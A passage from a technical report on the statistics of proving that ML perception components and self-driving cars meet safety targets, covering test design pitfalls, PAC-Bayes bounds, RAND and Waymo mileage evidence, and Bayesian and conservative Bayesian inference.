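Developers then release 140 systems, of which 40, or almost 30%, do not meet the target. In general,

> share of released systems that are not good enough = (1 − *g*) α / [*g* × power + (1 − *g*) α]

where *g* is the share of good systems before testing and α is 0.05 for a 95% test.

The calculation may make the test look worse than it is, because it assumes that every inadequate system is only just above the limit. A system whose failure probability is ten times the limit would almost never get through 2,995 encounters without a failure. Raising the test's power helps the developer, because more good systems pass, and also protects the public, because a smaller share of the released systems is inadequate. That share is almost half when good systems pass only 22% of the time, as in the flawless test above, and 20% when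 they pass 80% of the time.

Nobody knows *g* in practice, and the test result alone is not enough to determine it. Berk and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods instead, which require the assessor to state a prior openly.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Each test size in the table is valid only if the team chooses it in advance. Suppose a team plans 2,995 encounters but extends the test to 4,742 after one failure, to 6,294 after a second, and to 7,752 after a third. A component with *p* exactly 0.001 then has about an 11% chance of passing, instead of 5%. With unlimited extensions, it would eventually pass.

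Checking results more often can lead to more false claims. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of game-playing agents, simulated an evaluator who repeatedly checked an ordinary confidence interval as hands were played and stopped as soon as it showed an effect. In 61% of 2,000 simulated cases, the evaluator claimed an effect when there was none. Half of these false claims came within the first 59 of a possible 5,000 hands.

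A team that wants several chances to stop can divide the 5% among them. With four planned looks at 1.25% each, the first look requires 4,380 flawless encounters rather than 2,995. "Anytime-valid" methods, which *AnyRank* (2026) uses to rank robot control programs, stay correct however often the evaluator looks, but they usually need more data than a fixed test of the same power. Approximate versions are less reliable. In the *AV-AIVAT* simulations, an exact method produced no false claims over 5,000 hands, while an approximate one produced them in 10.4% of cases.

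An assessor can look for a dated test plan and compare it with the test report. If the plan specified 2,995 encounters and the report describes one failure in 4,742, the stated confidence is wrong.

### Testing many versions and tuning on the test data

A team that tests 20 versions of a detector and releases whichever passes has 20 chances to pass by luck. If all 20 have a failure probability of exactly 0.001 and their failures are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a test meant to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.001.

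When the team has fixed all 20 versions in advance, the correction only lengthens the flawless test from 2,995 to 5,989 encounters. It allows each version a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which keeps the total at 5%. The same correction applies to a single component with separate claims for rain, darkness and other conditions, but each condition then needs its own encounters. In the example from Priye and colleagues, with a true error rate of 5%, the number of checked answers per group rises only from 179 for one group to 450 for 50 groups and 600 for 500.

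This correction no longer works when developers use the test results to build the next version, as *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains. Suppose a detector fails in ten of 2,995 encounters, and the developers add those ten to the training data. The next version then passes the same test without a failure. But if it learned only those ten scenes, its failure probability on new roads is still about 0.003, three times the limit. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states more generally that when each model can depend on earlier test results, the guarantee from a held-out test set is exponentially worse in the number of models tested.

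The safest remedy is a fresh test set for every version, but 20 versions would need about 120,000 encounters. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests using old test sets for development once a new one replaces them. An option that needs fewer encounters is to reuse one test set, hide it from the developers and tell them only whether each version failed. Until a version passes, they learn only that every version so far has failed, so they cannot tune the system to the particular scenes in the test set, and the simple correction remains valid. This requires discipline, because engineers naturally want to look at the failures.

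Evidence suggests that reuse does less harm in practice than the theory allows. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when other researchers collected new test images and reran the models, accuracy generally dropped, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. The paper describes overfitting from reuse as "limited to non-existent".

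This is reassuring for benchmarks, but much less so for safety limits. With an error rate of 25% on 50,000 images, the standard error from random sampling is about 0.2 percentage points. Reusing the test set could have lowered the measured error by 0.1 points undetected, and a safety limit of 0.001 is itself only 0.1 points. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the team ran on the test set, and be suspicious if failures disappeared one by one between versions.

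### Normal approximations near zero

Many reports calculate confidence intervals with a formula that approximates the binomial distribution by a normal one. For an observed failure rate *p̂*, the 95% upper bound is

> *p̂* + 1.645 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

When there are no failures, *p̂* and the bound are both zero, whether the test had ten encounters or ten million. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that a bound of zero implies certainty merely because nobody observed an event.

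The formula's bound can still be too low when testing produces one failure. For a component with *p* = 0.001 and 2,995 encounters, the bound falls below the true value after zero or one failures, which happens 20% of the time instead of 5%. The problem extends beyond rare events. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

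Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, another approximation, to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. Their choice is reasonable for comparing language models, where average accuracy matters most. For a safety limit near zero, however, 2,703 flawless encounters would count as proof of *p* < 0.001 under the one-sided Wilson bound, although a component exactly at the limit has a 6.7% chance of achieving that. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) chooses Clopper–Pearson, despite its wider intervals, because the paper's safety guarantee needs coverage that holds for every sample size and every true value. Here, Clopper–Pearson requires only 292 more encounters than Wilson.

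### Why bounds from training data do not replace the test

Labelled test data are expensive, so a bound derived from the training data would be convenient. However, a network can memorise its training examples, so its error rate on them may understate its error rate on new data. *Generalisation bounds* therefore add a penalty to the training error for how closely the network may have adapted to those examples.

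The best-known modern family is called PAC-Bayes. It applies to a randomised network, whose internal numbers come from a probability distribution. Developers choose a distribution Q₀ before seeing the data, and training changes it to Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖Q₀), measures how far training moved it. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, work from a standard version of the bound. If the network makes no errors on *n* training examples, that version implies, with confidence 1 − δ,

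> *p* ≤ [KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√*n*/δ)] / *n*

For a held-out test with no errors, the corresponding bound is about ln(1/δ)/*n*. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 9.2 in the PAC-Bayes bound and 3.0 in the test bound, so PAC-Bayes would need about three times as much data to give the same bound, even if training had not changed the distribution.

But training has to move Q away from Q₀, and this divergence is usually the larger problem. In García-Pérez and colleagues' networks for recognising handwritten digits, KL(Q‖Q₀)/*n* was at least 0.033, so this penalty alone was at least 33 times a limit of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their best bound on the error rate was about 74%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

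Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, obtained much better figures for ordinary, non-randomised networks. They train a simpler substitute network for which a good bound exists, then use images held back from training to measure how often the two networks disagree. Adding the two bounds gives a bound for the original network. With PAC-Bayes for the substitute, the results at 99% confidence were:

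| Task | Error on test images | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.50% | 4.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.84% | 28.13% |

If the 0.50% came from 10,000 held-out images, the exact binomial bound at the same confidence would be about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the PAC-Bayes figure. Bazinet and colleagues obtained their tightest bounds, 1.79% for digits and 17.36% for CIFAR-10, by training a substitute on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, which is also a held-out test.

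PAC-Bayes bounds become tighter if developers use part of the data to choose Q₀. García-Pérez and colleagues leave this option out because, on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, it amounts to a train/test split with extra mathematics. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks remain significantly weaker than estimates from a held-out test. PAC-Bayes bounds, like the binomial bound, hold only for the domain that the examples come from.

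## Why the lowest failure rates cannot be shown by driving alone

A test team can complete the 3,000 failure-free encounters needed for a limit of 0.001. For road deaths, the same calculation requires hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. Aviation software engineers faced this problem long before anyone tried to certify a self-driving car.

### The 1993 argument about ultra-high reliability

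A common limit for critical aircraft systems is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to run such a system to see it fail. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, one failure would take about 10¹⁰ hours on average, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. A proper test would take even longer, because a single failure is very weak evidence about a rate.

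Littlewood and Strigini put the same difficulty as a forecast. Suppose a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no opinion about its failure rate beforehand. Then

> probability of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for that long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, its chance of running another million hours without failure is about one in 1,000.

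Neither calculation depends on what is inside the system. In a black-box test, engineers supply inputs and check outputs, so they learn only the number of trials and the number of failures. A neural network and a hand-written program that both run for 1,000 hours without failure get the same bound, even if one is a million times more reliable. Any stronger claim must also rely on something else, such as knowledge of the design, trust in a simulator, or an assumption that two components fail independently. Such claims are harder to support for trained networks. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance from the design.

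Demonstrating very low failure rates can still take impractically long when developers extrapolate from debugging, which means fixing each fault as it appears, recording how the failure rate falls, and projecting the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed six bugs. At ten inputs per second, the aviation target is a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted trend reaches that target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

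Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testing reveals frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a command and control system in which the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The same probably happens with a pedestrian detector, since developers soon find errors in common scenes and are left with errors in rare ones.

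Faster testing helps only if the system seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. But a car's camera supplies ten or more images every second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are correct.

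They also object when readers attribute to them a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system, the other evidence and the money available. This matters for cars because a company can put thousands of them on the road.

### How many miles it takes to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND. Their benchmark was the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle is no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

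The required mileage is lowest when no deaths occur during testing. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles, and even a vehicle with half the human death rate would usually fail a test that allows no deaths.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. The table gives these distances in miles at 95% confidence, with the human rate per 100 million miles in each heading.

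| Goal | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no events in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For the last row, the formula is

> miles = *r* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *r*)]²

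where *h* is the human rate per mile and *r* is the vehicle's true rate. The two numbers in the bracket set the confidence at 95% and the power at 80%. An improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles. Such tests would also cost many lives. Over 11 billion miles, the fleet that is 20% safer would still kill about 99 people, where human drivers would have killed about 124.

Large improvements are much easier to show. The formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths, but the Poisson multipliers still work. A vehicle that is 80% safer than human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing a 580-million-mile test that allows up to two deaths.

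Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release. They acknowledge that even their figures are optimistic, because these are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and considered them infeasible to demonstrate by testing. A vehicle that matches human drivers is just above that threshold, but one ten times safer is well below it.

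### The labelled data needed for perception

Testing perception on recorded images also means paying people to label them. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many images would be needed to show directly that a system is safer than a human driver. The estimate starts from the rate of German road deaths in 2019, which was 4.0 per billion kilometres.

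| Factor | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | Statistics for the low case, an assumed factor of 10 for the high case |
| Distance per labelled frame | 10 m | 1 m | Assumption |
| Multiplier for confidence | 2.99 (95%) | 9.21 (99.99%) | Calculation |
| Safety relative to people | 10 times | 100 times | Assumption |
| Perception's share of the risk | 1/2 | 1/10 | Assumption |
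| **Frames to label** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** | |
| Cost per frame | €0.775 | €22.50 | 5 to 90 minutes of work at €9.19 to €15 an hour, partly assumption |
| **Total cost** | **€1.16 trillion** | **€518,000 trillion** | |

In the low case, 250 million km with one frame every ten metres gives 25 billion frames. The confidence multiplier raises this to 75 billion, the demand for tenfold safety to 750 billion, and the half share for perception to 1.5 trillion. Labelling them would cost about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. (For the high case, the paper's text gives €51,800 trillion, but its own factors multiply to ten times that.)

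The high case needs about 15,000 times as many frames as the low one. The choice of confidence level explains only a factor of three. The remaining factor of 5,000 comes from assumptions that Gottschalk and colleagues label "ad hoc". For example, they expect people to demand far more of machines than of themselves, by a factor of 10 to 100, but admit they have no deeper justification for that factor and call for more research on it.

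The total therefore depends heavily on the target. If automated cars only had to match human drivers, the low case would fall to 150 billion frames and about €116 billion. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data by another factor of 127, to 1.2 billion frames and about €0.9 billion, which a large company could afford. With both changes, the high case would still need 1.8 trillion frames.

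The estimate is odd because nobody needs labelled images to notice a death. Labels are useful for counting perception errors, which are far more common than deaths. A team that knew how often an error leads to a crash, which is the crash rate in Salay and colleagues' template, could manage with far fewer frames. But it would have to justify that conversion, and Gottschalk and colleagues wanted to estimate what direct evidence would require without such assumptions. For the same reason, they include frames that contain no other road users, since some fatal crashes with driver assistance began in scenes that people would have thought harmless. Their figure is best read as an estimate for a team that takes almost no shortcuts. They then examine redundant networks as one way to lower it.

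### What robotaxi fleets have shown

The 100-car fleet that RAND imagined is small by today's standards. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet is adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes.

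| Crash outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

All three differences are statistically clear. Even for serious crashes, with only three events, the 95% upper bound is 7.75, or 13% of the 58 expected. Injury crashes were also rarer for pedestrians (by 93%), cyclists (86%) and motorcyclists (82%). Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer, but rear-end crashes were only 48% rarer.

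Results for single cities can be much weaker than they look. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, a reduction of 100%. Human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's fatal crash rate is not yet clearly different from that of human drivers. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 2.98 deaths over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo's record included no deaths, that would be slightly below the 3.00 needed for 95% confidence. With one death, Waymo would need about 430 million miles, which its fleet could reach in less than a year at its present pace. The national rate is only a rough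 guide, because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's crash comparison covers city streets.

Waymo cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes caused by human mistakes, but simulating human crashes does not test for mistakes that only an automated car would make.

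So Kalra and Paddock's easiest target for deaths is now within reach, but their harder ones are not. At 200 million miles a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years. Waymo gathered its evidence by carrying passengers on public roads, so that evidence could not have justified the original decision to release the cars. Waymo bases that decision on a separate safety case and uses the crash data to check it afterwards.

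### Disputes about the human benchmark

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result for reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

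The IIHS researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They kept only 22% of all companies' public-road crashes with the automation switched on, including 64 for driverless Waymo cars. Other researchers might choose differently, but even if the IIHS team had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as it counted, the reduction would still be 36%. IIHS criticizes the federal reporting system because companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors.

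In its injury comparison, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records, though it acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the 82% reduction it reports would be about 74%. It makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Koopman objects that Waymo's cars are new, while the average American car is about 12 years old and less safe. Waymo replies with a study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles. In that study, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. This largely answers the objection for injuries, although Waymo took part in the study.

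Others object that the benchmark average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that it aims to measure its cars' effect on current traffic, and that nobody has good figures for the miles driven by sober, attentive people. It also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

For serious crashes, these disputes hardly affect the conclusion. If the right benchmark were only half of the one Waymo uses, Waymo's three crashes would still be 90% fewer than the 29 expected. For deaths, a stricter benchmark makes safety harder to demonstrate. To show it was safer than drivers with half the national death rate, a fleet would need to drive about 545 million miles without a death.

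Adjusting the benchmark cannot extend the results to places where the cars have not driven. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison includes no appreciable snowfall. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proof of safety across many environments will take billions of miles in more varied conditions. Waymo is right that far fewer miles are enough to establish a large difference in injury crashes, but only for the cities where it collected the data.

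### Why fleet data do not test one perception model

A crash rate describes a whole vehicle in traffic, so it depends on more than the perception component. Route planning, braking, other sensors, remote staff who advise the car in unusual situations, and the behaviour of other road users also affect it. If a camera network often misses pedestrians but another sensor detects them, the crash record can still be good. Some of Waymo's 183 injury crashes may have had nothing to do with perception.

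The record does set an upper limit on how often perception errors cause crashes, because those crashes cannot be more frequent than crashes overall. But this limit applies only to the network in that car, with its particular sensors and safeguards, so a developer could not apply the same figure to the network in a car with a single camera.

An average failure rate can also hide a specific fault. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a recall after several Waymo cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. A fault that occurs only at such sites barely changes a failure rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles, but it could be very dangerous for the people working there.

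The software also changes while the miles accumulate. RAND's calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues explain that this means a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions. Strigini notes that manufacturers keep updating their systems, although he thinks it would be absurd to treat every update as a vehicle with no history. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because separating them by version would leave too few crashes in each group for a clear comparison. It adds that recent versions contribute most of the miles.

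Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far, but it gives only indirect evidence about the version now on the road. Suppose one version drives for three months and covers about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have about ten serious crashes over that distance, which is enough to reveal a large improvement. But they would cause only about 0.55 deaths, so a version as deadly as the average driver would have a 58% chance of causing no deaths in that time.

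## Using Bayesian inference and choosing a prior

A new software version has driven few kilometres, but its assessor usually has other relevant knowledge. Earlier versions may have a good record, the new one may have done well in simulation, or a simpler backup system may be able to stop the car when the main one fails. The classical confidence bounds of the previous two sections do not use this knowledge. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses it as a prior distribution for the failure probability and updates the prior with the test results. The assessor then reads a credible bound from the updated distribution, called the *posterior*.

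### How test results update a prior

For failures per encounter, the most convenient prior is a *beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to

> *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹

The numbers *a* and *b* set its shape. With *a* = *b* = 1 it is flat, so every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If the component fails in *k* of *n* independent encounters, the probability of that result is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two:

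> *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹ × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = *p*ᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

This is another beta distribution. The assessor only has to add the number of failures to *a* and the number of successes to *b*.

With the flat prior and no failures, the posterior probability that *p* is at most *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺¹. For a limit of 0.001, this reaches 95% after 2,994 encounters, one fewer than the classical test needs. People who misread 95% confidence as a 95% probability are therefore almost exactly right if a flat prior describes what they knew beforehand. It rarely does, because it implies that, before any testing, the component has a one in 1,000 chance of meeting the limit and the best guess is that it fails in half of all encounters.

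For failures per hour, the matching prior is a *gamma distribution*. If the failure rate is λ, and the component fails *x* times in *t* hours, the update is

> λᵃ⁻¹e^(−*b*λ) × λˣe^(−*t*λ) = λᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹e^(−(*b* + *t*)λ)

Here the assessor adds the number of failures *x* to *a* and the test hours *t* to *b*. The posterior mean is (*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *t*), so the prior works like an earlier test of *b* hours with *a* failures. Berk and colleagues mention that some statisticians count *a* − 1 failures instead, which matters when the real test has no failures.

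### A sensor with a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour

Berk and colleagues apply the gamma update to a single sensor, such as a lidar or radar, that may make at most one safety-relevant error in ten million hours. They use the *Jeffreys prior*, a standard choice when there is no prior information. It gives equivalent answers whether an engineer works with the sensor's failure rate or the average time between failures. Here it sets *a* to 0.5 and *b* to practically zero.

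After *t* hours without an error, the 95% credible bound is 1.92 / *t*. The sensor therefore needs 1.92 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, compared with 3.00 × 10⁷ under the classical method. A gamma prior with *a* = 1 and *b* near zero would reproduce the classical figure. The Jeffreys prior saves more than ten million hours, about 36%, without any further evidence about the sensor. The test would still take one car almost 2,200 years, which Berk and colleagues consider infeasible in most practical contexts. If the sensor made one error in that time, the credible bound would be 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the target.

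They call this prior conservative because it gives the sensor only a 1.13 × 10⁻¹¹ probability of meeting the target before the test, but that figure depends on the choice of *b* and does not show caution. With *b* exactly zero, the area under the prior is infinite, so it gives no probabilities until someone chooses a small positive *b*. The published figure corresponds to *b* = 10⁻¹⁵ hours. Choosing *b* = 10⁻¹³ hours would make it ten times higher without changing the length of the required test.

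Almost all of the prior's weight lies on very high failure rates, which the first failure-free hours rule out. After that, the result depends on the prior's shape near the target. The Jeffreys density increases towards zero, so it gives rates below 10⁻⁷ about 2.4 times as much weight as rates between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. A flat density would give the two ranges equal weight, and this difference is why the test is shorter.

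### Why the prior dominates when failures are rare

The choice between these two priors matters much less once a test has produced some failures. Dividing the number in the table by the hours driven gives the 95% credible bound.

| Failures in the test | Flat prior (*a* = 1) | Jeffreys prior (*a* = 0.5) | Extra driving with the flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.92 | 56% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 3.91 | 21% |
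| 2 | 6.30 | 5.54 | 14% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 16.34 | 4% |

A test with ten failures gives a fairly good estimate of the failure rate, and most reasonable priors then lead to similar answers. If the test has no failures, it shows only that the rate is probably low, and the estimate depends on how the prior distributes probability among the rates consistent with that result.

Forecasts are even more sensitive. After *t*₀ failure-free hours, the gamma update with *b* near zero gives

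> probability of no failure in the next *t* hours = [*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)]ᵃ

With *a* = 1, this is Littlewood and Strigini's formula from the previous section. That prior and the Jeffreys prior are both meant to represent ignorance, but switching to the Jeffreys prior raises the chance that a system repeats its failure-free run from 50% to 71%, and the chance that a system with 1,000 failure-free hours survives another million from 0.1% to 3.2%.

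An informative prior has a larger effect. Suppose a developer counts encounters instead of hours and sets *a* = 1 and *b* = 2,000 because a similar detector completed 2,000 encounters without a failure. The test needed to support a limit of 0.001 then shrinks from 3,000 encounters to 1,000, and two-thirds of the evidence comes from a different detector.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could defend the whole curve of a prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that a complete prior often adds assumptions that nobody has justified, and that these can decide the result when a test has few failures or none. They developed a version of *conservative Bayesian inference* for automated vehicles, in which the assessor states only two beliefs:

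- With probability θ, the failure probability is at most ε, the goal that the developers worked towards.
- The failure probability is certainly no lower than some tiny value *p*₀, because even a perfect driving system cannot prevent a burst tyre.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The method takes the one that gives the least support to the claim. If the claim is that *p* is at most *L*, and the test of *n* encounters has no failures, the theorem gives

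> probability that *p* ≤ *L* is at least θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *L*)ⁿ]

This holds when *L* is above ε. For any stricter claim, the lower bound is zero no matter how long the test runs, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better than ε.

The formula describes a prior with only two possible values. The component either exactly meets the goal, with probability θ, or is just bad enough to violate the claim, with probability 1 − θ. The proof starts from an arbitrary prior and makes it worse step by step.

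1. It divides the possible failure probabilities into three ranges: up to ε, between ε and *L*, and above *L*. One well-chosen point in each range can stand for everything in it without changing the answer.
2. Any weight between ε and *L* supports the claim, and the assessor's beliefs do not require any there, so the proof moves it above *L*.
3. Among good components, those at ε gain least from a clean record. Among inadequate ones, those just above *L* are the most likely to get through the test. The proof puts the remaining weight at these two points.

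Solving for the length of the test, with *c* as the required probability, gives

> *n* = ln[*c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − *L*)]

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a detector fails in at most one in 10,000 encounters, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails in at most one in 1,000. The formula gives 830 failure-free encounters, compared with 2,995 for the classical test. A count over 1,000 hypothetical detectors confirms this. In the worst case, 900 of them have a failure probability of 0.0001, and about 828 of these complete 830 encounters without a failure. The other 100 have a failure probability just above 0.001, and about 44 of them also pass. Of the 872 that pass, 95% therefore meet the one-in-1,000 target.

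### How much depends on θ

| Prior belief θ that *p* ≤ 0.0001 | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 94% | 215 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

An assessor who is already 95% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 needs no test, because they are then at least 95% sure that it is at most 0.001. If the assessor's belief is below about 56%, the method requires more encounters than the classical test. A goal more ambitious than 0.0001 shortens the test very little. An assessor who was 90% sure that the failure probability was practically zero would still need 747 encounters.

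The safety argument therefore depends mainly on the reasoning behind θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar past systems that passed similar checks, taking the fraction that turned out to be free of safety faults, and lowering it to be conservative. Failure-free simulation could justify raising it again. Their main hope is a backup system without machine learning that brings the vehicle to a safe stop and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

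This is a sensible source of belief about a whole vehicle, but it provides little evidence about a pedestrian detector on its own. If a team tested the detector to justify its 90% belief, it would need 23,025 failure-free encounters to show a failure probability of at most 0.0001 with 90% confidence, nearly eight times as many as testing the weaker claim directly. The shorter test makes sense only if the belief comes from a source that takes less effort than testing and is about as trustworthy. The team also must not count the same encounters twice, once to justify θ and again in *n*.

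Overestimating θ is dangerous because the short test does little to correct the error. A detector whose failure rate is just above the limit has a 44% chance of completing 830 encounters without a failure, compared with a 5% chance of passing the classical test. If only half of the detectors meet the goal and the rest are just above the limit, 32% of those that pass will be inadequate.

### From failure-free miles to miles with deaths

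Zhao and colleagues use this method to repeat the RAND calculation for road deaths. They assume that an assessor starts with 90% belief that a vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, and they set the lowest possible rate at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. To be 95% sure that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor then needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in RAND's calculation. An assessor who starts with 10% belief needs 476 million.

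The advantage disappears when somebody dies. The next table gives the miles needed for two claims, each at the 95% level.

| Method | 43 deaths, at most 0.87 per 100 million miles | One death, at most 0.41 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 4.97 billion | 243 million |
| Flat prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 948 million |
| Conservative, θ = 90% | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

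Zhao and colleagues estimate that, with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others. The classical row overstates the contrast because it uses RAND's normal approximation, which is unreliable for a single death. With one death, an exact classical bound would require about 1.15 billion miles, the same as the flat prior, so the conservative method requires a little over three times as much.

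Failures change the worst-case prior. A component with a failure probability near *p*₀ would almost never fail, so even a single failure is strong evidence against a probability that low. The worst-case prior therefore moves the weight θ from ε down to *p*₀ whenever that makes the observed result less likely. In the detector example with *p*₀ = 10⁻⁶, one failure raises the requirement from 830 encounters to 7,660, compared with 4,742 for the classical test.

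The result then depends on *p*₀, which made no difference before. Each further tenfold reduction in *p*₀ adds about 2,300 encounters, so with *p*₀ = 10⁻⁹ the total is 14,557. For the 43 deaths, raising the lowest possible rate from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹¹ per mile would cut the requirement from 79 to 34 billion miles. Oddly, a developer who has seen a failure can help its safety case by arguing that its product could never have been extremely good. An assessor should ask for *p*₀ in writing before the test.

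### No prior is conservative for every question

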